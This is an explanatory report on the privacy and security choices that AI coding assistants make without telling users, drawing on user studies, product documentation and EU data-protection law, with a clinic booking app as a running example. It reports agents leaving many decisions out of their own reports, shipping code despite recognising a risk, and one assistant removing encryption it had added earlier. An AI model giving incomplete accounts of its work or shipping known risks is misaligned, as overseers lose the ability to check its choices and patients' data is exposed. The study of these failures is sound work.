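On 40 small tasks, the plugin listed 262 decisions, of which 116 (44%) came only from the independent review. This is the closest published figure to a count of the choices that agents leave out of their reports. The figure is rough because the plugin matches entries by their wording and may count one decision twice. The independent review also missed 89 decisions that the agent had reported. Each task changed a single function, so probably few of the decisions were like choosing a data retention period.

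The plugin also made the reports more informative. With it, 46.3% of reported decisions explained what the request left open, what the agent chose and what else it could have done, up from 2.9%. In the Brotli example, the coding took 40 seconds and cost $0.47. The report took another 90 seconds, and the report and a background test together added $0.23.

### Clarifying a client's requirements

The small gains in CONTRA's final code may understate how much questions can help, because short puzzles leave out much less than a request for a whole application. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger projects, adapted from 100 software jobs on the freelance site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent got an incomplete request and could question a model that played the client and had the full requirements. The agent then built the software alone. A project passed only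 if it met every acceptance test.

The researchers ran two inexpensive models under four conditions.

| What the agent could learn from the client | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% | 5% |
| Answers to questions before and during coding | 26% | 13% |
| Answers to questions before coding only | 49% | 39% |
| The full requirements at the start | 75% | 71% |

Asking before coding made a very large difference. Part of it probably comes from the tests, which depend on how the program starts and what form its input and output take. The researchers told agents to ask about these details, and an agent that couldn't ask might have built something useful that the tests couldn't run. Even so, answers from the client clearly helped.

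Surprisingly, agents did worse when they could keep asking questions during the work. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents mixed up new answers with earlier assumptions and half-finished code. They didn't test this explanation, and stronger models might do better. The original Upwork conversations offer some support for asking questions early. On average, 69% of the requirements that clients added after their first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation.

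The agents also stopped asking too soon. Across nine models, they had fully obtained only about a third to a half of the hidden requirements when they started coding. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 67 of the 100 projects.

Real clients would probably be less helpful than the simulated one. The simulated client answered every question, and a second model checked each reply before the agent saw it. The second model sent back replies to 561 of 4,418 questions, and about 260 of those changed from wrong to right. A busy clinic owner has no one checking her replies, and she may answer the first three questions carefully and agree to the rest. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests.

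The simulated client also had the answers in advance. If asked how long to keep photos, the clinic's owner would have to make a decision rather than report one, which takes more effort and some idea of the consequences.

### Recording decisions with Aporia

Two experiments tested how programmers respond when a tool shows them the choices. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that asks yes-or-no questions about a planned feature, five at a time, and gives reasons for each answer. It keeps the answers in a list called the Decision Bank, which the programmer can edit. The assistant turns each decision into a set of tests, then writes the code and checks it against them.

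The researchers recruited 14 people, six of them professional software engineers and the rest students. Each person worked on two tasks for a website that manages conference papers, one with Aporia and the other with Claude Code, and had 25 minutes per task. Both tools ran Claude Sonnet 4.6. One task was to decide who could see a paper's details, which resembles the clinic's question about who can read records. Aporia might ask, for example, whether to hide reviewers' names from authors.

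Afterwards, without looking at the code, participants described the rules they thought they had built. One wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the code let those users open the paper itself. On average, 4.7% of the rules participants described conflicted with the code when they used Aporia, compared with 12.1% when they used Claude Code. After adjusting for the task and the order of the tools, the researchers estimate that Aporia made such conflicts 79% less likely. The sample is small, and the plausible range for this reduction is 45% to 92%.

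The more relevant measure for silent defaults is the number of rules in the code that participants didn't mention at all. This averaged 1.7 per person with Aporia and 2.6 with Claude Code, but the difference could be due to chance. So the study shows that participants understood the rules they knew about more accurately with Aporia, but it is less clear that they knew about more rules. Nine participants did say that Aporia raised things they hadn't considered.

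People made about three times as many decisions with Aporia, yet they rated the mental effort about the same for both tools. Since every task had the same time limit, the study doesn't show whether Aporia would slow people down. The effort may also have stayed low because people accepted some choices without much thought, as they often do with defaults, even when a tool asks about them. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions. Another would normally have rejected a limit of three reviewers per paper but accepted it because the existing code already had one.

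Participants liked the Decision Bank but seldom read the tests. Aporia is also limited to decisions that a test can check. It could record that receptionists may not open a diagnosis, and perhaps that photos disappear after 30 days. It would have more trouble with a rule that the hosting company deletes its own backups after a month, because the app's code can't control those backups.

### Alternatives at key points in the code

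*HILDE* works on a smaller scale, inside the code as the assistant writes it. A language model writes code piece by piece and gives each possible next piece a probability. Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025), in *HILDE*, used these probabilities to find alternatives that the model had considered. A second model judged which ones would make a real difference, and the tool highlighted those points and explained the options. In one example, the assistant suggests this line for storing a password:

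```python
hashed_password = hashlib.sha256(password.encode()).hexdigest()
```

SHA-256 is too fast to protect passwords well. The tool highlights the name of the method and offers slower ones, including scrypt. The scrypt option is also flawed because it uses the same salt for every password. In the example, the programmer then replaces the highlighted salt with random data.

Eighteen people, most of them students, did four short security-related tasks, two with HILDE and two with an ordinary completion tool that used the same model. The researchers asked for code that participants would be comfortable publishing but didn't tell them to focus on security. Participants' code had an average of 2.67 vulnerabilities with HILDE, 31% fewer than the 3.89 with the ordinary tool. Participants deliberately fixed a vulnerability 42 times, 71% of them while using HILDE. Every solution written with the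 ordinary tool stored passwords insecurely.

Participants spent about 76 seconds on each suggestion before accepting it, up from 36. They also took about 30% longer to finish a task (8.6 minutes instead of 6.6), though the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. As with Aporia, they didn't report more effort.

The researchers used a 2024 model and chose tasks on which it was likely to write vulnerable code. Both agents in the Amplifying test already hashed passwords well, so highlighting password-hashing code would matter less now.

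HILDE can also make a partial fix look complete. In a task about opening files from only one folder, participants often chose an alternative that blocked one way out of the folder. No one using HILDE blocked the other way, a shortcut file that points outside the folder. One person using the ordinary tool did, after reading external documentation.

HILDE probably wouldn't help with the clinic's photos, because it can highlight only code that the model writes, not a missing deletion step. The owner would also have to read code to use it. Aporia's questions are in plain English, so she could in principle answer them, but nobody has tested them on people who don't program.

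### What current products offer

Several products already have tools for asking and planning. Anthropic's documentation describes one that lets Claude pause and ask the user one to four multiple-choice questions, each with two to four options. Helper agents that Claude starts for part of a job can't use this tool, so one building the photo storage couldn't ask the owner directly. The documentation's examples are about which database to use and whether a mobile app should work on several platforms.

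According to Cursor's *Plan Mode*, the agent studies the project, asks questions and writes a plan that the user can edit before any coding starts. Cursor recommends this for complex or unclear work and suggests skipping it for quick changes. Adding a photo upload might well look like a quick change. Replit's *Plan Mode* similarly lets users discuss and plan an app without altering its code or data.

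None of these pages describes a step that raises privacy or security choices, and none reports how often such questions come up. The nearest evidence is the Aporia study, which compared Aporia with Claude Code as a planning tool. One of its two tasks was entirely about who could see what. Participants answered 13.5 times as many of the assistant's questions with Aporia as with Claude Code. Users can also miss a choice that is in the plan. After working with Claude Code, one participant said, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan."

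Checks before publication deal with security more directly. Lovable's documentation describes automatic checks for missing row-level rules, rules that give everyone access, and outside packages with known vulnerabilities. The second of these addresses Palmer's complaint that Lovable's first scan looked only at whether rules existed. The automatic checks take about 10 to 15 seconds, according to Lovable's announcement. A user can publish despite a critical finding unless an administrator has blocked this. A deeper scan, which has a category for private data, runs mostly when someone starts or schedules it.

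Replit's *Project Security Center* describes a similar arrangement, with a light scan while the agent builds and another before publication, and a setting that can block critical problems. Replit's *Agent security scans* describes a longer review for paying customers, which the user has to start. It takes up to 15 minutes and looks for personal data going into logs or to outside companies. The clinic's owner could learn from that review about two of the settings she left open, but only after the agent had chosen them.

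These pages describe what the scans look for, but not how much the scans find or miss. Like the vulnerability benchmarks, the scans look for mistakes, and neither company's description of them mentions how long an app keeps its data. Bappy and colleagues propose that tools ask programmers to confirm security requirements before writing sensitive code, but none of the products is described as doing this routinely.

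## Which choices should reach the user

The products described above can ask questions, but their documentation doesn't explain which privacy choices deserve one. A simple argument for telling the user about some of these choices has four steps:

1. Some settings trade one person's interest against another's.
2. Whoever runs the app answers for those settings.
3. Nobody can answer for a choice they never saw.
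4. So the assistant should disclose what it chose.

The conclusion seems right, but the argument needs some repair.

### Testing the argument

The first premise is hard to deny, since retention periods and administrators' access both involve such trade-offs, although the competing interests often belong to the same patient. But an owner may also need to know about a choice that involves no trade-off between people. In Deng and colleagues' audit, one function "encrypted" tokens with Base64, and the app's owner needed to know that this was only good enough for a demo.

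In most businesses, whoever runs an app is responsible for it, and European law supports this view. But that person isn't always the one using the coding assistant. If a receptionist builds a clinic's booking app in her lunch hour, the clinic is responsible for it, but the doctor who owns the clinic may never see a warning in her chat window. The assistant therefore has to disclose its privacy and security choices in a form the receptionist can pass on.

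The third premise is the weakest. If "answer for" means taking the blame, people often answer for choices they never saw. The second premise uses the phrase in that sense, but the third is true only if "answer for" means giving reasons for the choice. A better version is that someone who will take the blame for a setting should be able to see it in time to change it. Most people would probably accept this claim about fairness.

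A coding assistant doesn't need to report every choice, just as a clinic that hires a programmer doesn't expect to hear about every line of code. The clinic can leave the choice of hash function to any competent programmer. But how long to keep photos depends partly on whether the clinic's doctors look at old ones. Even an excellent programmer doesn't know that, so a good programmer would ask.

The assistant is well placed to tell the user about these choices because it made them and is already talking to the user. For defaults inherited from the hosting provider, it may have to look up what the provider does. It also needs a checklist to catch choices it would otherwise miss.

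### Who is legally responsible for a default

Two EU laws deal directly with defaults: the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), and the Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024).

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
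| GDPR, Article 5 | Controllers, who decide why and how to use personal data | Keep data that identifies people no longer than its purpose needs | May 25, 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 25 | Controllers | By default, use only the data each purpose needs | May 25, 2018 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Annex I | Manufacturers of "products with digital elements" | Supply products with a secure default configuration | December 11, 2027 |

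The clinic is the controller of its patients' data. Article 5 of the GDPR makes it responsible for following the data protection principles and requires it to be able to show that it does, with no exception for settings it didn't know about. An owner who doesn't know how long her app keeps patient data would struggle to show that it keeps the data no longer than necessary.

Article 25 explicitly covers how much personal data an organisation collects, how long it keeps it and who can access it. By default, personal data must not be accessible to an indefinite number of people unless the individual acts to allow it. A photo link that anyone can open is hard to reconcile with that rule.

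The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explained the duty in *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020). Bird & Bird's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines on Data Protection by Design and by Default*, a law firm's summary of the draft, quotes a definition of defaults that includes any value assigned in a software application that affects these matters. A retention period written by a coding assistant would count. The duty applies to controllers of every size, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines on Data Protection by Design and by Default*. It also applies when the controller buys the software, and RPC's *EPDB guidelines* notes that a controller may have to turn off parts of an off-the-shelf product that it doesn't need.

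None of this gives the assistant a retention period to put in the code. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *How long should personal data be held to meet the obligations imposed* that the GDPR sets no specific retention periods and that organisations must also consider their other legal duties. If national law requires the clinic to keep medical records for years, and the photos are part of those records, deleting them after 30 days could be illegal.

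The Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't cover the clinic's booking page, which runs in a browser. The act applies to products supplied commercially in the EU, and its recitals exclude websites that don't support such a product. But if a company sold a booking app for phones, the act would cover both the app and the server the company built for it. The company would have to limit the data to what the app needs and let users permanently delete their data, where its risk assessment makes these requirements relevant.

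For a tailor-made product, the manufacturer and a business customer can agree on a less secure default, but the customer can't agree to a setting nobody has mentioned. The act also requires manufacturers to tell users about a product's security properties, its foreseeable risks and how to remove their data. Someone who vibe coded an app would find that information very hard to write without a list of what the assistant chose.

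Products on the market before December 11, 2027 are exempt from most of the act unless someone substantially modifies them later. But the reporting duties in Article 14, which have applied since September 11, 2026, cover older products too.

The company behind the coding assistant has few direct duties under these rules. It doesn't become the controller of patients' data just because its model wrote the app. If it also hosts the data, it usually has security duties as the clinic's processor, but the clinic still decides how long to keep the data. The EDPB offers recommendations and encouragement to companies that only produce software. In *Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2017), the legal scholar Lee Bygrave predicted that flaws in Article 25 would probably limit its influence on how people build information systems. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an assistant that people install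 may itself be a product that its maker must secure, but that wouldn't obviously make the company the manufacturer of its customers' apps.

So the law mostly holds the clinic responsible for choices the assistant makes, which Deng and colleagues call "responsibility misalignment". This is a reason for the assistant to disclose its choices, but neither law clearly requires it to.

The GDPR may change soon. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on October 21 that the member states had agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the final text still had to be negotiated, and on November 17 *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the changes as planned. The main amendments listed in *The 2025 European Commission EU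 digital omnibus package*, a summary of the original proposal by the law firm Kennedys, don't include changes to storage limitation or Article 25.

### Four policies for an open choice

An assistant that notices an open choice can handle it in four ways.

| Policy | What happens with the clinic's photos | Where it works best | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose silently | The assistant picks a period and doesn't mention it | Choices with an accepted answer | The owner finds out after a leak or a lost record |
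| Choose the protective option and report it | The app deletes photos after 30 days, and the closing message mentions this | Choices that are easy to change later | The owner doesn't read the message |
| Ask first | The assistant asks how long the doctors need the photos | Choices that depend on facts about the clinic | The owner gets tired of questions or guesses |
| Refuse to publish until someone settles it | The app works with test data but can't accept real patients | Serious or irreversible harm | The owner clicks anything to get past the block |

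An assistant can choose a password hash without telling the user if it chooses a sound one. It should report nearly every other choice in at least a line, which the owner can read in a few seconds.

Deng and colleagues' replay experiment gives good reason to adopt the fourth policy, because agents sometimes recognised a risk and shipped the code anyway. Deng and colleagues recommend that an unresolved risk trigger a structured block instead of a warning or a code comment. They also recommend that the harness turn common unstated requirements, such as permission checks on the server, into rules that it enforces at every stage. Privacy International proposes a milder measure, warnings or stop screens for both the people who build apps and the people who use them.

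A block should be rare, because people learn to click through anything that appears often. It makes little sense while the app contains only invented patients, so it should come just before the app accepts its first real one.

In the experiment with simulated clients, agents did better when they asked questions before coding than when they kept asking during the work. The assistant should ask at the start who may read which records, because the answer affects the whole design. But a retention period is usually one number in one place, so the assistant can build the deletion feature first and get the number later.

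### A rule for choosing between asking and reporting

The following rule is only an illustration, and nobody has tested it on real users. Let *p* be the chance that the assistant's pick is wrong for this owner, *r* the chance that she reads the report and corrects a wrong pick, and *L* the loss if the wrong setting stays.

If the assistant reports its pick, the wrong setting stays with probability *p*(1 − *r*), so the expected loss is *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. If it asks and the owner answers correctly, that loss disappears, but she has spent time on the question. The assistant should therefore ask when

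*extra cost of asking* < *p*(1 − *r*)*L*

The table applies this to two of the clinic's choices, with invented numbers.

| | Hash function | Retention of patients' photos |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the pick is wrong (*p*) | 1% | 50% |
| Chance that the owner corrects it (*r*) | 0% | 30% |
| Loss if it stays wrong (*L*) | $100 | $5,000 |
| Expected loss from reporting | $1 | $1,750 |
| Extra cost of asking | $5 | $20 |
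| Result | Don't ask | Ask |

The assistant is choosing among several sound hash functions, so a poor pick causes only some inconvenience later. If there were a real chance of it picking an unsafe one, it should run a check rather than ask the owner, who can't tell a safe hash from an unsafe one. In that case *L* would be much larger, so the formula would wrongly favor asking.

For retention, the answer doesn't depend much on the exact numbers, because the loss would have to fall below about $57 before reporting became the better choice.

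The rule assumes that the owner's answer is always right. If she answers wrongly with probability *q*, asking still leaves an expected loss of *qL*, and the condition becomes

*extra cost of asking* < (*p*(1 − *r*) − *q*)*L*

With the retention numbers, *p*(1 − *r*) is 35%. If the owner gets the answer wrong 20% of the time, asking her still saves $750 before subtracting the cost of asking. If she gets it wrong 40% of the time, asking makes things worse even if it costs nothing.

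### What AI developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidelines for model behavior, took a similar approach in its 2025 versions. It called for models to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of a question. Usually the model should do its best with the request, state any important assumptions and make them easy to correct. It should be readier to ask when a wrong assumption would do more harm.

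In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to pay attention to a user's unstated standards and to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. On long autonomous tasks, where waiting for a reply would cause delays, Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices clear and reversible. It should also share relevant information by default, although the deploying company's legitimate business reasons can outweigh this.

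These principles are sensible, but they leave the hard part, deciding what to ask the user, to the model's judgment. A model could follow the advice about ambiguity and still never ask about retention, because the clinic's request doesn't mention it. The exception for business reasons also matters for commercial app builders, whose instructions the clinic's owner never sees. The guidelines describe how the companies want agents to behave, but the experiments above suggest that agents often behave differently.

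### Objections

The most obvious worry is question fatigue, since each question makes the next one more annoying. In pilots of Aporia, a tool designed by Kasibatla and colleagues, participants felt overwhelmed if too many questions appeared at once, so the tool shows five at a time. In the main study, four of the 14 participants found some questions irrelevant, and one of them called some too detailed and others too obvious. Another would normally have stopped after five or six questions but found the later ones useful. The participants were all programmers. A clinic owner may have patience for about three questions, so the assistant should rank possible questions by expected loss and ask only the top few.

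A second problem is that novices can't judge technical questions like "Do you want a customer-managed encryption key?", so the assistant should decide those itself. But a question like "How long after a visit do your doctors look at a patient's photo?" is about her own clinic, which she knows better than any model does. Putting the question in terms of her work should lower *q*, though some novices will still get answers wrong. If she doesn't know, the assistant can choose whichever option is easier to undo and remind her later.

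A more serious objection is that the harm often falls on people who aren't in the conversation. If a thief gets the photos, the patients suffer most. An owner who considers only her own losses may prefer to keep everything forever, and telling her about the setting won't stop her. The loss in the rule should therefore include the patients' losses. For the same reason, an assistant shouldn't offer some options at all, such as letting strangers open patients' photos.

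Disclosure to the owner still helps patients indirectly, because a clinic can't tell them how long it keeps their photos unless it knows. But disclosure doesn't replace the legal limits on what the owner may choose.

Protective defaults can also cause harm. When the EDPB consulted on its draft guidelines, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2020) argued that automatic deletion should be a design option, not a requirement, because it is sometimes better to let the user decide. The association represents companies that would have to build the deletion features, but its point is fair. The GDPR's security principle covers accidental loss and destruction as well as unauthorised access. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth, the draft guidelines also stated that people who need data in critical situations must be able to reach it. An app that locks out a doctor during an emergency, or deletes the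 only photo of a changing mole, fails the patient even if no data is stolen.

The policy of choosing the protective option and reporting it has a real weakness, because "protective" can mean two opposite things. A stricter access setting is usually safer, since the owner can loosen it the next day. But a stricter deletion setting is riskier in the short term, because a deleted photo can't be recovered. The assistant could build the deletion feature but leave it off until the owner chooses how long to keep photos, as long as the app can't keep collecting them indefinitely without an answer.

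### The clinic's choices, sorted

Here is one way to handle the ten matters that the clinic's request left open.

| Matter | Setting until the owner changes it | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read records | Only the clinician the patient booked | Asks before coding |
| Retention of photos | No deletion during testing | Asks, and blocks publication without an answer |
| Deletion of accounts | The button sends a request to the clinic | Asks, because a duty to keep records may apply |
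| Sharing links | Login needed, and the link expires within an hour | Reports, and blocks publication if a stranger can open a photo |
| Backups | Weekly copies, which the host keeps for a month | Reports together with the retention period |
| Contents of logs | Time, type of event and a random record number | Reports |
| Analytics | A count of bookings on the clinic's own server | Reports |
| Session length | Logout after 15 idle minutes | Reports |
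| Password rules | At least 12 characters, plus a code for staff | Reports |
| Encryption | The host's built-in encryption | Reports |

That leaves three questions. The order is debatable in places. A clinic that depends on online advertising might want to be asked about analytics, and one with mostly elderly patients might want to discuss the password rules.

After the owner answers, the assistant could give her a short record of the result. Aporia's Decision Bank is a useful model, but it records what the programmer decided. The clinic's record should also include what the assistant and the hosting provider chose.

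| Setting | What the app does now | Who chose it | How the assistant checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' photos | Deletes them five years after the last appointment | Owner | Moved the test clock forward, and the photo was gone |
| Backups | A deleted photo can survive in a backup for another month | Assistant | Read the host's backup settings |
| Reasons for visits | The booked clinician can read them; the administrator must first type a reason | Owner | Tried to open one from a test administrator's account |
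| Photo links | Need a login and expire within an hour | Assistant | Opened a link without logging in, and the app refused |
| Logs | Contain no names or reasons for visits | Assistant | Made a test booking and read the log |
| Encryption | Uses the host's built-in encryption and key | Host's default | Read the storage settings |
| Closed accounts | **Not settled:** erase the records or keep them? | Waiting for the owner | Publication is blocked |

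The table includes the last column because an agent's account of its own work can leave things out, as the test of Fang and colleagues' plugin showed. The assistant should also repeat the checks after every change, since Privacy International's assistant removed encryption it had added earlier. A receptionist who built the app can forward the table to the doctor who owns the practice, and the doctor can answer the last question without opening the code.
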